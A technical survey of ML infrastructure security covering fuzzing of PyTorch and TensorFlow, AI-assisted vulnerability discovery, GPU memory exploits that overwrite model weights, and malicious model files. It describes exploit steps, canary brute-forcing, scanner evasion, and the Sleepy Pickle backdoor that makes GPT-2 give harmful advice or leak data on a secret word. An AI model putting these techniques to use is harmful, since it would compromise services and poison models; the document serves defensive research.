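### Other ways to recognise a bug

A fuzzer's oracle is its rule for detecting that something has gone wrong. IvySyn uses crashes as its oracle. Later tools added other oracles and new ways to build valid calls.

Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, argue that coverage works after all if the fuzzer's bytes first pass through a good harness, a small program that turns them into a legal call. TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution requires a picture tensor and a filter tensor with four dimensions each, one of six data types, and four strides of which the first and last must be 1. Suppose a fuzzer picks among 20 data types, gives each tensor between zero and four dimensions, and uses a random byte for each stride. The chance of meeting those conditions is

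6/20 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/256 × 1/256,

or about one in 5.5 million, and the filter's shape must also fit the picture's.

The tool FlashFuzz uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to write a harness for each function from its documentation. The harness for convolution maps any byte to one of six types, always uses four dimensions, sets the outer strides to 1 and copies the number of channels from the image to the filter. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. An established coverage-guided fuzzer then ran each harness for eight hours.

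FlashFuzz flags crashes and also runs each function on both a CPU and a GPU to check whether the results agree, which can reveal errors that don't cause a crash. It found 42 new bugs in the latest versions of the two frameworks, including 14 inconsistencies between the devices, 8 invalid memory accesses that crashed the program and 7 arithmetic exceptions.

These results conflict less with IvySyn's than they seem to. When Qin and colleagues tested FlashFuzz, removing the documentation cut the share of valid PyTorch inputs from 65% to 34%, and removing a set of ready-made functions for building tensors eliminated the crashes in their sample. They didn't test it without coverage guidance, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the value of valid tensors than for that of coverage guidance.

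*GPU-Fuzz* uses a sanitizer as its oracle, in this case Nvidia's tool for GPU code. Two of its developers spent about a month turning the documentation of 13 kinds of operation into 45 constraints. For a convolution, the main one is

output size = (input size + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1)/*S* + 1,

where *P* is the padding added at each edge, *K* the filter's width, *D* the spacing between the filter's points and *S* the stride. A constraint solver finds values that fit, such as an input of 128 and an output of 126 with *P* = 1, *D* = 1, *K* = 5 and *S* = 1. GPU-Fuzz then forbids some of those values and asks for another solution, so the tests spread out over the legal calls.

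It found 13 bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven were invalid memory accesses. Five of those raised no error in the framework, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would probably have missed them. One was an out-of-bounds write in a PyTorch pooling function, which an output width of 67,108,607 can trigger.

| Fuzzer | How it builds a valid call | What it treats as a bug | Result |
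|---|---|---|---|
| IvySyn | Argument types from the C++ source | Crash | 184 crashing functions |
| FlashFuzz | Harness written by a language model | Crash, or CPU and GPU disagree | 42 new bugs |
| GPU-Fuzz | Handwritten constraints and a solver | Sanitizer report or failed call | 13 new bugs |

The results column is not a ranking of the tools. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole networks, reported an average of 296 bugs, compared with 106 for GPU-Fuzz. Most of the NNSmith bugs were numerical mismatches, while 26 of the GPU-Fuzz bugs were memory errors.

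### Errors that the tests miss

Fuzzing and sanitizers carry over well to a framework's C++ code on the CPU once the fuzzer can build valid tensors. The remaining gaps come mostly from the oracles, which determine whether a test has failed.

AddressSanitizer catches overflows into the forbidden bytes next to a block. If ten four-byte numbers fill a 40-byte tensor, it reports a write to an eleventh, even though the program might never have crashed. A write to the thousandth may jump over the forbidden bytes and land in another tensor. The sanitizer would miss that write because its map marks the memory there as permitted. Like CHERI, AddressSanitizer misses overflows between tensors that share one large block, unless the framework marks where each tensor ends.

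Comparing results from CPUs and GPUs covers some of those cases, but it needs a tolerance because the devices round differently and add numbers in different orders. FlashFuzz allows a relative difference of 1% and an absolute difference of 0.001, so scores of 10 and 10.1 count as equal. That difference could be enough to swap a classifier's top two answers. PyTorch's developers rejected four of the FlashFuzz team's reports, some because they considered the difference between the devices acceptable. The comparison also fails when the CPU and GPU versions contain the same mistake. *XAMT* (2025) reduces that risk by matching equivalent functions in different frameworks, which are less likely to share errors.

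Limits that keep a fuzzer fast can also restrict which bugs it finds. By default, FlashFuzz keeps each dimension below 16 and each input within 128 bytes. Even a tensor with four dimensions of 15 has only 50,625 elements, far too few for the element count to overflow a 32-bit integer. Large single arguments can still trigger bugs, but the fuzzer will miss any bug that needs a huge tensor.

All three tools also test one function at a time. IvySyn left out 80 TensorFlow functions because they share data with other calls, but use-after-free bugs often depend on such sharing.

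### Bugs found by AI systems

In FlashFuzz, a language model writes the harness and a conventional fuzzer finds the bug. Newer models search the source code directly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 1,094.

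Anthropic says the projects underpin much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure. They may well include machine learning software, but the report names no framework, so the 90.6% can't be read as a rate for PyTorch or TensorFlow. The 42 bugs from FlashFuzz are more direct evidence, though the model played a smaller part in finding them.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The bottleneck is now the people who check and patch bugs. Qin and colleagues needed 10 to 30 minutes to check each potential bug. According to Anthropic, a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to report bugs more slowly.

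Different models also find different bugs. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects. Echo began with 446 findings and kept 121 after removing duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no input could reach. The three models had only one of the 121 in common, and 100 came from a single model. A search that finds nothing new may therefore reflect the limits of the model used more than the state of the code.

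### Which crashes count as vulnerabilities

Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVE numbers for memory-safety problems in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022. Many advisories for the framework describe a single Python call with an absurd argument. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3369* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the caller asks an audio function for 2,147,483,647 filter channels and TensorFlow crashes. The sample program in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3294* has a function named `fuzz_jit`, which suggests that someone found the bug by fuzzing. Anyone who can add such a Python call to a program can already make the program exit or delete its files, so the crash gives them no new ability.

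Maintainers have written this objection into their rules. TensorFlow's security policy treats models as programs, and accepts memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". The maintainers ask reporters to demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's published models. PyTorch's *Security Policy* also equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and does not count the risks it lists under that heading as vulnerabilities.

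CVE numbers don't always reflect the maintainers' view. Corgea lists one for a crash in a PyTorch pooling function, with a severity of 3.3 out of 10 and a note that the attacker needs local access. DepScope lists an advisory for a PyTorch program that may crash or hang because its developer forgot to stop the profiler, a tool for measuring speed. Tokarev and Itach (2026) report in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* that they couldn't complete disclosure with the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, and that another company assigned ten CVE numbers instead.

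Researchers reasonably reply that applications pass outside data to these functions. Christou and colleagues point to Watson Discovery, an IBM service built on TensorFlow. IBM warns in its notices about TensorFlow bugs that an attacker could exploit them "by sending a specially-crafted request". TensorFlow's maintainers can't know which arguments every such service exposes.

Whether an outsider could cause such a crash therefore depends on who supplies the argument. A user often controls the numbers in a tensor and sometimes its shape, but the developer normally fixes the axis. IvySyn's results can be roughly divided this way for PyTorch, which takes single numbers and lists as separate arguments from tensors. Of the 49 Python programs, 34 relied on an extreme, zero or empty value for a number or a list, and 14 on a tensor with an unusual shape. The last reused the test's original arguments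 in a different combination. Most of these crashes therefore needed an argument that a user would control only in an unusual application. Although the total is a fair measure of how many checks were missing, it is a poor guide to how many services an outsider could attack.

PyTorch's maintainers treat memory corruption as a vulnerability when it crosses a boundary they promised to defend. In their policy, they describe one restricted mode for loading model files as secure, to their knowledge. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) records a vulnerability, with a severity of 8.8, in which a file could corrupt memory even in that mode.

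A missing check is usually easy to add, so developers have reason to fix these bugs whether or not they call them vulnerabilities. The label matters more to operators who rely on CVE numbers. A working exploit would settle whether many of these bugs are vulnerabilities, and exploits are getting cheaper to build. Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research* that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 separate flaws in the Linux kernel at about $1,280 each. A similar search of TensorFlow could test which of its crashes an outsider can trigger through a production model.

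## 2021 to 2026: memory errors on graphics processors

Most of a model's arithmetic runs in GPU kernels, and *GPU-Fuzz* found out-of-bounds accesses there that raised no error in the framework. The harm such an access can do depends on how the GPU arranges and protects its memory. Researchers have worked mainly on Nvidia's GPUs.

### Three kinds of memory

A GPU runs a kernel as thousands of threads. It groups the threads into blocks and runs each block in warps of 32 threads, which normally execute the same instruction at the same time. The threads use three main kinds of memory.

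| Memory | Location | Threads that share it | What an out-of-bounds access usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | The GPU's main memory chips | All threads in all of the program's kernels | Other global data and any running thread's local memory |
| Local | The same chips | None: each thread has its own | The same thread's local memory |
| Shared | On the processor chip | The threads of one block | The same block's shared memory |

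Global memory holds the weights, the users' inputs and the KV cache, and local memory holds each thread's stack. The main memory chips also hold the kernels' instructions.

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, worked out how the GPU keeps the stacks apart. On an RTX 3080, they ran a kernel in which 32 threads each filled an array of ten four-byte numbers, then copied out the GPU's memory. All the threads used the same address for the array, but each got its own numbers because the hardware also takes the thread's identity into account. The arrays turned out to be interleaved. The first numbers of all 32 threads came first, then all the second numbers, so that number *i* of thread *t* was at

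base + 128*i* + 4*t*,

with both counts starting from zero.

The page table gives the threads' stacks a second set of addresses, each of which refers to the same byte whichever thread uses it. Any thread can use these addresses to read or change another thread's stack. Thread 1's first number is stored four bytes after thread 0's.

Instructions for local memory normally use a 24-bit address, which covers only 16 MB, so a stack overflow usually stays within one thread's stack. Instructions for global memory use full-length addresses, so an attacker who controls an unchecked index into a global array can reach the model's weights, the program's instructions and every running thread's stack.

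CPU memory protections don't automatically cover code running on the GPU. The GPU has its own instruction set and compiler, and its own page tables, which Nvidia's driver manages, so each protection has to be built again for it. *cuCatch*, a 2023 paper on a debugging tool, explains that CPU platforms have more guardrails than CUDA because a long series of attacks made them necessary.

### Which protections Nvidia's GPUs have

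Two studies from 2016 concluded that attackers could not run injected code on a GPU, because code and data seemed to be separate, and could not reach return addresses. Guo and colleagues found otherwise on five GPUs from four generations, the first of which Nvidia released in 2017. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) then examined a Quadro T400 with newer software. Nvidia's manual for release 13.4, *CUDA Compiler Driver NVCC*, describes the compiler's current options.

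| Protection | What the hardware and software provide | Date of finding |
|---|---|---|
| W^X | Nothing: the GPU runs data as code and lets kernels overwrite code | 2024 |
| Read-only pages | A working read-only bit, which the driver leaves unset | 2024 |
| ASLR | On if the operating system's ASLR is on, but without effect on virtual GPUs | 2024 |
| CFI and shadow stacks | Nothing in use | 2025 |
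| Canaries | A compiler option, off by default | 2026 |

The page-table format has no bit to mark a page as executable or not, so full W^X would need a hardware change. Write protection needs no such change because the format already has a read-only bit. Guo and colleagues set this bit on a page by hand while a program was running, and the GPU then blocked all writes to that page. They suggest that the driver set it on pages that hold code. The same bit could in principle protect the weights of a model in service from stray writes by a faulty kernel.

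These tests did not include Hopper or Blackwell, Nvidia's newer server GPU generations. In 2026, *GPU-Fuzz* repeated the claim that GPUs lack W^X, but relied on earlier work for it.

Guo and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had not adopted canaries, but Roels and colleagues tested Nvidia's canaries a year later. This may be because Guo and colleagues used CUDA releases up to 12.4, while Roels and colleagues used 12.6. According to the manual, the compiler adds canaries only to functions it classifies as high-risk. Roels and colleagues found that it skipped functions with no buffer larger than 40 bytes, and they hijacked one of those functions.

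They also found that a failed canary check stops the kernel but not the program that launched it, and that the next kernel gets the same canary. An attacker can therefore guess the canary one byte at a time, overwriting only the first byte, trying up to 256 values until the check passes, and then moving on to the next. Seven of the eight bytes are random, so this takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁶ if the attacker had to guess all seven at once. On a CPU, a failed check normally ends the whole program. The team recommends a new canary for every kernel launch, which would prevent byte-by-byte guessing.

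The two teams also disagree about ASLR. Guo and colleagues found that the driver's library of GPU code always loaded at the same address, even with full randomization. Roels and colleagues found that its address changed, and that some addresses had up to 20 random bits. But the GPU shifts all code pages by the same amount, so one leaked code address reveals the rest, as with a library on a CPU.

### Overwriting a model through a GPU kernel

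According to Guo and colleagues, Park and colleagues published the first attack of this kind, Mind Control, in 2021. They used a GPU memory error to make deep learning frameworks' predictions no better than guessing. Like the researchers of 2016, they could not find the return address on their two GPUs, which were older designs, but they discovered that kernels could overwrite code pages.

Guo and colleagues attacked a PyTorch image-recognition service on an A100 server GPU. The service ran in a virtual machine, a common arrangement in the cloud, so ASLR had no effect. They knew of no suitable bug in the framework and added one themselves. A function that multiplies a matrix by a vector copied part of the vector into a 64-element array on each thread's stack without checking the length. A picture that was too large produced a vector that was too long, which let a remote user trigger the overflow:

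1. The attacker sends an oversized input that contains GPU instructions.
2. Each thread copies its part onto its stack. The excess replaces the return address with the address of the copied instructions.
3. When the function returns, the GPU runs these instructions, which write a large number over chosen weights.
4. Later users get answers from the altered model.

In a second version, the attacker reused an instruction already in the driver's library instead of injecting any. That instruction stores a number at an address, and the attacker controlled only the address. The table gives each model's accuracy after the attacks changed a tenth or all of the weights in its first layer.

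| Model | Before | Injected code, 10% of layer | Injected code, whole layer | Reused code, 10% of layer | Reused code, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

The first two models choose among ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The reused instruction did less damage because the number it wrote happened to be small, like most real weights. It also did less damage to three small language models. Even with the whole first layer overwritten, the largest model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 42.0% to 35.0%, while injected code reduced all three to guessing. W^X would have prevented the code injection and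 so limited the damage here, but only because the reused instruction happened to write a small number.

The researchers planted the bug, so the experiment measures how much harm an overflow can do, not how likely one is. They cite an earlier survey that found 13 overflows in 7 of 175 GPU programs. GPU-Fuzz later found real out-of-bounds accesses in PyTorch, which makes such a bug more plausible, although an attacker would still need one that outside input can trigger. The attack also requires the function to keep its return address on the stack. GPU compilers usually leave it in a register, and move it to the stack only if the function calls itself or runs short of registers. The attacker must also know where the weights are.

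### Code reuse on the GPU

On x86 processors, many gadgets come from jumping into the middle of an instruction. Such jumps are very hard on recent Nvidia GPUs because all instructions are 16 bytes long and aligned in memory. Guo and colleagues found only 52 usable gadgets in the driver's library, too few for arbitrary computation.

Roels and colleagues found 278 gadgets in the newer version. They also found a way to use code that the earlier study had discarded. A gadget normally has to load the next return address from the stack, but much GPU code ends in a return that takes its address from a register the code never loads. The team used an ordinary gadget to load two return addresses into different registers, one for itself and one for the fragment that runs after it. TensorFlow's GPU code contained 606 ordinary gadgets and 9,295 such fragments. The driver's library alone was enough to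 carry out any computation.

On a GPU, the attacker also has to give every thread the same chain of gadgets, because about a third of the gadgets make a thread wait for the rest of its warp. If the threads are executing different code, the program can freeze.

Roels and colleagues assumed that the GPU had W^X, although theirs did not, so adding it would not stop their attack, just as it did not stop code reuse on CPUs. They list CFI, shadow stacks and code-pointer integrity as possible remedies that researchers have yet to assess on GPUs.

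### Attacks that leave the kernel's control flow alone

An attacker who wants a model to give wrong answers may not need gadgets, because inputs and weights share global memory. In a simple test from *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a loop writes past the end of a 32-byte buffer and changes the block next to it. The GPU reports no error, since both blocks belong to the program. If the second block held weights, the overwrite would be a data-only attack on the model, which canaries, W^X and CFI don't prevent.

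Attackers can also target the data that coordinates threads. *Gerrymandering the Warp* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied kernels in which the threads of a warp vote. Suppose each thread checks one record and the kernel accepts the batch only if every thread approves. If thread 5 finds a bad record but an attacker has removed that thread from the stored list of voters, the remaining threads all approve and the kernel accepts the batch. The kernel has still run the right instructions in the right order, so CFI would not detect the attack.

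In all 102 test cases, the corrupted data led to a wrong decision. The decision was correct in every case when the program derived the list from trusted data, or checked it against trusted data, just before the vote. The tests contain the weakness by design, so they don't show how many real programs have it. Ordinary model arithmetic is less exposed than kernels that use such votes to admit or reject data.

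An error on the GPU can also spread to the host computer. Recent Linux kernels and Nvidia drivers support a feature that lets GPU kernels access CPU memory directly, which makes programming easier. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues describe their exploit of this feature as the first to start from the GPU. Singh and colleagues cite it as a case of a GPU error corrupting CPU memory. When the feature is on, a faulty GPU kernel can damage the host's memory as well as the GPU's.

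### From a model file to a GPU kernel

The bug in the PyTorch experiment was artificial, but a case presented at the CanSecWest security conference in 2026 involved production software. In *AI Security at Scale*, Keys and Yuen traced values in a model file to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU. The file went through GPTQModel, a tool for quantized models, which store weights in fewer bits to save memory. The read occurred where the software launches a kernel to convert the compressed weights back to ordinary numbers. The kernel was written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code.

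Files for quantized models contain many numbers that are later used to compute addresses. For example, a row of 4,096 weights might be divided into groups of 128, each with a 16-bit scale by which the kernel multiplies the group's weights. The row's 32 scales take up 64 bytes, and the file assigns each weight a group number from 0 to 31. If the file gives 1,000 instead, a kernel that doesn't check the number will read two bytes at offset 2,000, past the end of the 64-byte table, and multiply the weight by whatever is there.

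Keys and Yuen list group numbers and scale counts among the values that cause such problems, but in their summary of the GPTQModel case they don't specify which value was at fault. A loader that validates each field separately can miss a conflict between two of them. The long-established remedy is to compare the largest group number with the number of scales before launching the kernel. This would take little computation because it needs to happen only once, when the model loads.

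The case shows that an untrusted file can cause a memory error on the GPU. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker could gain, because the error is a bad read, which can crash the program or corrupt a weight but doesn't let the attacker write to memory. It also shows that Triton code can look like Python without having Python's bounds checks.

Rust checks array bounds, and its compiler can produce code for Nvidia GPUs. A Rust compiler test shows that the compiler ignores a request for canaries on these GPUs, which matters less because of the bounds checks. Rust also normally prevents two threads from changing the same data at once. This is awkward for kernels in which thousands of threads write to one array, and programmers may have to switch off some of Rust's checks to write such kernels.

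### Data left behind

A GPU can leak data even when every access is within bounds. When a program frees a block of memory, the data in it stays there until something overwrites it. If the next user of the block reads it before writing to it, they get the previous user's data.

Roels and colleagues cite several studies of GPU leaks. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) is about reading a language model's responses from leaked GPU memory, and *Whispering Pixels* (2024) exploits registers that a program reads before writing to them. Singh and colleagues confirmed that memory from CUDA's usual allocation function remains readable after a program frees it. Reading freed memory of the type that CUDA can move between the CPU and GPU causes an error instead, because the driver removes that memory from the page table.

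Inference servers routinely reuse GPU memory. Jain and colleagues point out that PyTorch holds on to this memory to avoid requesting more from the driver, and that the same pages may serve different tensors, requests or users. A kernel that reads a page before its new data is written could therefore mix one customer's data into another's answer.

Bounds checks don't help, because the program reading the old data stays inside its own block of memory. Nvidia's tool for finding uninitialized reads caught all four cases that Singh and colleagues gave it, so developers can find such mistakes in their own kernels. But neither the tool nor a memory-safe language in the victim's program protects against another customer who writes a kernel to collect old data. The driver or hardware has to clear memory before it passes from one customer to another.

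### Checking bounds on the GPU

Compute Sanitizer, Nvidia's standard tool for finding memory errors, misses most of the kinds that Singh and colleagues tested. They wrote 149 small programs and first ran each without any tool to confirm, where possible, that the error changed or exposed data. The sanitizer's memory checker found the error in 18 of the 144 programs it applied to, or 12.5%. The results were the same on an RTX A5000, an A100 and a GH200.

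The checker reports accesses to memory that no block occupies. It caught overflows that crossed a freed gap, but missed those that went straight into a neighbouring block of ordinary global memory. It caught reads of freed memory only until the program reused that memory. The test suite covers many rare situations, so the 12.5% is not the share of real bugs the checker would find. But overflows into neighbouring blocks, which it missed, are the kind most likely to change a model weight. GPU-Fuzz relied on Nvidia's sanitizer, so its count of seven invalid accesses is probably too low.

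CUDA 13.1 added a stronger check. According to NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection*, the compiler can now attach to each pointer the start and size of its memory block, which reveals overflows into neighbouring blocks and in some cases cuts the overhead to nearly a tenth. Singh and colleagues describe the older method, so their results probably don't reflect the new option. This option is still only for testing, because according to the compiler manual, a program built with it must run under the sanitizer.

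Several prototypes aim for lower overhead:

| Prototype | Method | Average slowdown | Extra memory | Works on existing GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuCatch (2023) | Compiler adds bounds checks | 19% | 12.5% | Yes |
| GPUArmor (2025) | Compiler adds checks, new hardware speeds them up | 2.3%, simulated | Two words per block | No |
| CuSafe (2026) | Tagged pointers, with bounds stored beside the data | 13% | 0.3% | Yes |

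cuCatch keeps four bytes of records for every 32 bytes of data. For the 26 GB of weights in a 13-billion-parameter model, that comes to 3.25 GB, which the server would otherwise use for conversations.

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) stores only the start and size of each memory block, 16 bytes in all. When a kernel starts, added code looks up these limits for the pointers the kernel received. The code carries the limits through any pointer arithmetic, and the kernel checks them before using the pointer. Searching such a compact list is slow, so the design adds a small cache for recent results. GPUs also tolerate delays well because they switch to other threads while one waits, and accesses to global memory made up only about 6% of the instructions in the programs studied.

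Unlike GPUArmor, GPUShield (2022) can track only a limited number of blocks, because it stores a table position in the unused bits of each pointer. With seven spare bits it can track 128 blocks, but three of the 28 kernels that Ibn Ziad and colleagues examined used more than a thousand.

Its 2.3% figure comes from simulations of 28 kernels from scientific, graphics and 5G software. None of them ran a neural network or used local memory, which the design leaves to software checks. Guo and colleagues planted their overflow in local memory, so the hardware alone would not have stopped it.

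In *CuSafe*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for catching memory errors on real language models, using commercially available GPUs. The tool puts a tag in each pointer and stores a buffer's bounds next to the buffer. To catch uses of expired data, it also tracks which stack data is current and varies the addresses it gives out. Across 44 programs, including two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the average slowdown was 13%. The *CuSafe* project page reports a slowdown below 15% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

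That overhead is just above 10%, and Szekeres and colleagues found that defences with more than about 10% overhead rarely come into general use. The project page also reports 100% accuracy, but the paper's security test had only 33 programs. The 149 programs from Singh and colleagues would be a harder test.

Machine learning frameworks rely on Nvidia's closed-source libraries, which their users cannot recompile, so checks inserted by a compiler don't cover those libraries' kernels. A hardware-only version of GPUArmor avoids recompilation and slowed programs by 2.2% in simulation. It gives each block of memory and the pointers to it matching tags, so it can miss an error when two blocks happen to have the same tag.

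The other obstacle, which also limits CHERI and AddressSanitizer, is that PyTorch divides large regions of memory among many tensors, so it would have to supply the tool with the start and end of each tensor.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a program from the owner of the machine it runs on. According to Jain and colleagues, hardware encrypts data moving between the CPU and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and between GPUs in the same protected group. It also prevents the cloud provider's software from reading the GPU's memory. A company can then run its model on rented machines with less need to trust the provider.

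The weights are not encrypted in the GPU's memory, because kernels read them constantly and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who gets around the access controls, for instance by attaching a probe to the hardware, can read the weights. If one machine in a cluster lacks the feature, the weights or data it handles are also exposed. Jain and colleagues say that the feature adds delays of about 10% to 20% and that most services run without it.

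Confidential computing does not correct memory errors. A faulty kernel inside the protected area has the same access to the weights as any other kernel there, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues note that memory errors remain exploitable in such environments.

Jain and colleagues' defence, CloakLM, makes copied memory harder to use. It loads the layers in random order and scatters each tensor over 2 MB physical pages, which it reshuffles from time to time. It also fills the connection to the CPU with meaningless traffic to slow copying. The program still finds its weights through the page table, and the team measured no slowdown in ordinary use. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, CloakLM cut the share of address ranges on neighbouring physical pages from 91.41% to 2.38%.

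To test CloakLM, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried different arrangements of its pages until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time when it was in use. The 32 pages of a 64 MB model can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

An attacker might not need to try whole arrangements, because pages from the same layer may have similar statistics that could help in sorting them. The test did not cover that approach. Like ASLR, CloakLM hides the location of data but not its contents, so anyone who obtains the page table can undo it. It also does little against an attacker who writes to memory. Shuffling the layers makes a chosen weight harder to hit, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model's accuracy can overwrite any weights within reach.

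## 2022 to 2026: model files that run code when loaded

Several common model file formats let a file's creator choose which functions the victim's computer calls while loading it. An attacker who publishes a model in one of these formats may therefore not need a memory error or a flipped bit, which the attacks described so far rely on.

### Pickle as a small programming language

A program saves a model by turning its objects into a sequence of bytes. Rebuilding the objects from those bytes is called deserialization. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, stores instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order.

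Most pickle instructions put a value on a stack or combine values into a list. Rebuilding some objects requires a function call, so pickle also has a REDUCE instruction, which takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. PyTorch, for example, has a function just for rebuilding tensors, but REDUCE can call any function that Python can import.

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, give an example with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They add a few instructions near the start of its file, which make the victim's computer list the files in the current folder:

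| Step | What the pickle interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up, by name, Python's function for running a system command | function |
| 2 | Adds the text of the command | function, text |
| 3 | Wraps the text as a list of arguments | function, (text) |
| 4 | Carries out REDUCE, which calls the function | result |

The interpreter then rebuilds the network as usual, and the user gets a working model.

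None of the main classical defences interferes with this. W^X allows it because the processor runs only Python's own machine code and reads the pickle as data. ASLR makes no difference because the file gives the function's name and Python looks up the address. CFI allows the call because Python's interpreter legitimately calls whatever function its input specifies. Memory-safe languages do not prevent it either, since ordinary Python code is already memory-safe and a pickle interpreter written in Rust would carry out the same four steps. Hu and colleagues noted in 2016 that interpreters make data-only attacks easier, but their attackers still needed a memory error to reach the interpreter.

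Casey and colleagues examined 4,023 of the most downloaded model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They classed 59% of the 22,834 model files as unsafe. That includes files in ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, although their ONNX attack worked only if the victim separately ran part of the file's metadata. Pickle and the formats built directly on it accounted for 8,604 files, or 38% of the total.

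A malicious pickle can attack the model instead of the computer. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes Sleepy Pickle, in which the added instructions change the model while it loads. The company used it to make the language model GPT-2-XL state that drinking bleach cures the flu. The change increased the file's size by less than 0.1%, and whether the payload acted depended on the computer's time zone. Another version replaced the function that answers requests with one that recorded users' data and returned it to anyone who typed a secret word. Costales and colleagues had needed administrator rights to patch a running model, but with Sleepy Pickle the victim installs the patch by opening the file.

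### Scanners on model hubs

Hugging Face responded by scanning uploads. Its pickle scanner lists the functions that a file imports and marks those that Hugging Face considers dangerous. By 2024 it had flagged only 38% of the files that Casey and colleagues called unsafe, mainly because it didn't cover formats other than pickle. It also did not flag 3,468 of the 8,604 pickle-based files in that group.

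It is hard to list every dangerous function because Python's libraries contain many that can run code indirectly. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on 15 such functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 11, and the others caught 7, 14 and 15. The scanners did worse when the researchers varied the packaging. No scanner recognised more than five of ten ways to wrap a malicious pickle, and none could read any of the five compressed versions.

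In March 2026, an attacker used an old PyTorch archive format to package a malicious file on Hugging Face. The file was presented as part of a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but it was only 10.2 kB long. It opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The file stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before Ali and Case found it.

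Scanners also raise many false alarms. When Ali and Case ran the four scanners on 10,000 models, at least one scanner flagged 565 of them, of which only 8 were malicious. A user who sees that many false warnings will probably start ignoring the scanners.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch's developers took the opposite approach and listed what a file may do. With the option `weights_only=True`, now the default, the loader accepts only tensors and simple values such as numbers and text, and does not import functions outside that list.

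In April 2025 the researcher Ji'an Zhou reported that a file could run code even in this mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. In the advisory, which Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reprints, Zhou points out that PyTorch's documentation had treated the mode as safe, so people chose it to avoid this risk.

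*Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), by the software security company JFrog, had described a similar gap four months earlier. PyTorch can also store a model in TorchScript, a second small language with its own interpreter. The restricted mode limited the pickle instructions but not the TorchScript ones, which include a command to save a file. JFrog built a model that overwrote files of the attacker's choice as soon as the victim gave it an input. Zhou later gave a talk on the dangers of TorchScript, so the two attacks probably used the same gap. The restricted mode also had the memory-corruption bug that OSV recorded in 2026, so it still needs the older defences.

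Restricted loaders also refuse some harmless models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce these refusals. It analyses a library's source code to find the functions each type of model needs, and permits only those. In Ali and Case's comparison, it blocked all 84 malicious files in a test collection but refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

### A format that stores only numbers

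Hugging Face's safetensors format, first released in September 2022, contains no instructions to run. A file starts with an eight-byte number giving the length of the header, followed by the header itself in JSON, a plain text format for names and values, and then the tensors' numbers. By March 2024, 41% of the model files that Casey and colleagues examined used this format.

Loading such a file does not call any function chosen by its author. The weights can still contain a trojan, and the program that parses the file can still have memory errors. Malformed files have triggered such errors in parsers for GGUF, another weight format.

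Safetensors also doesn't store the model's architecture, so libraries often read it from a configuration file next to the weights. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple passed such settings to Hydra, a tool that creates objects from a written description. The developers expected the description to name one of their own classes, but Hydra calls any function the description names. Two of the libraries used only safetensors for weights, and in Apple's library the malicious text could be in the metadata of the safetensors file itself.

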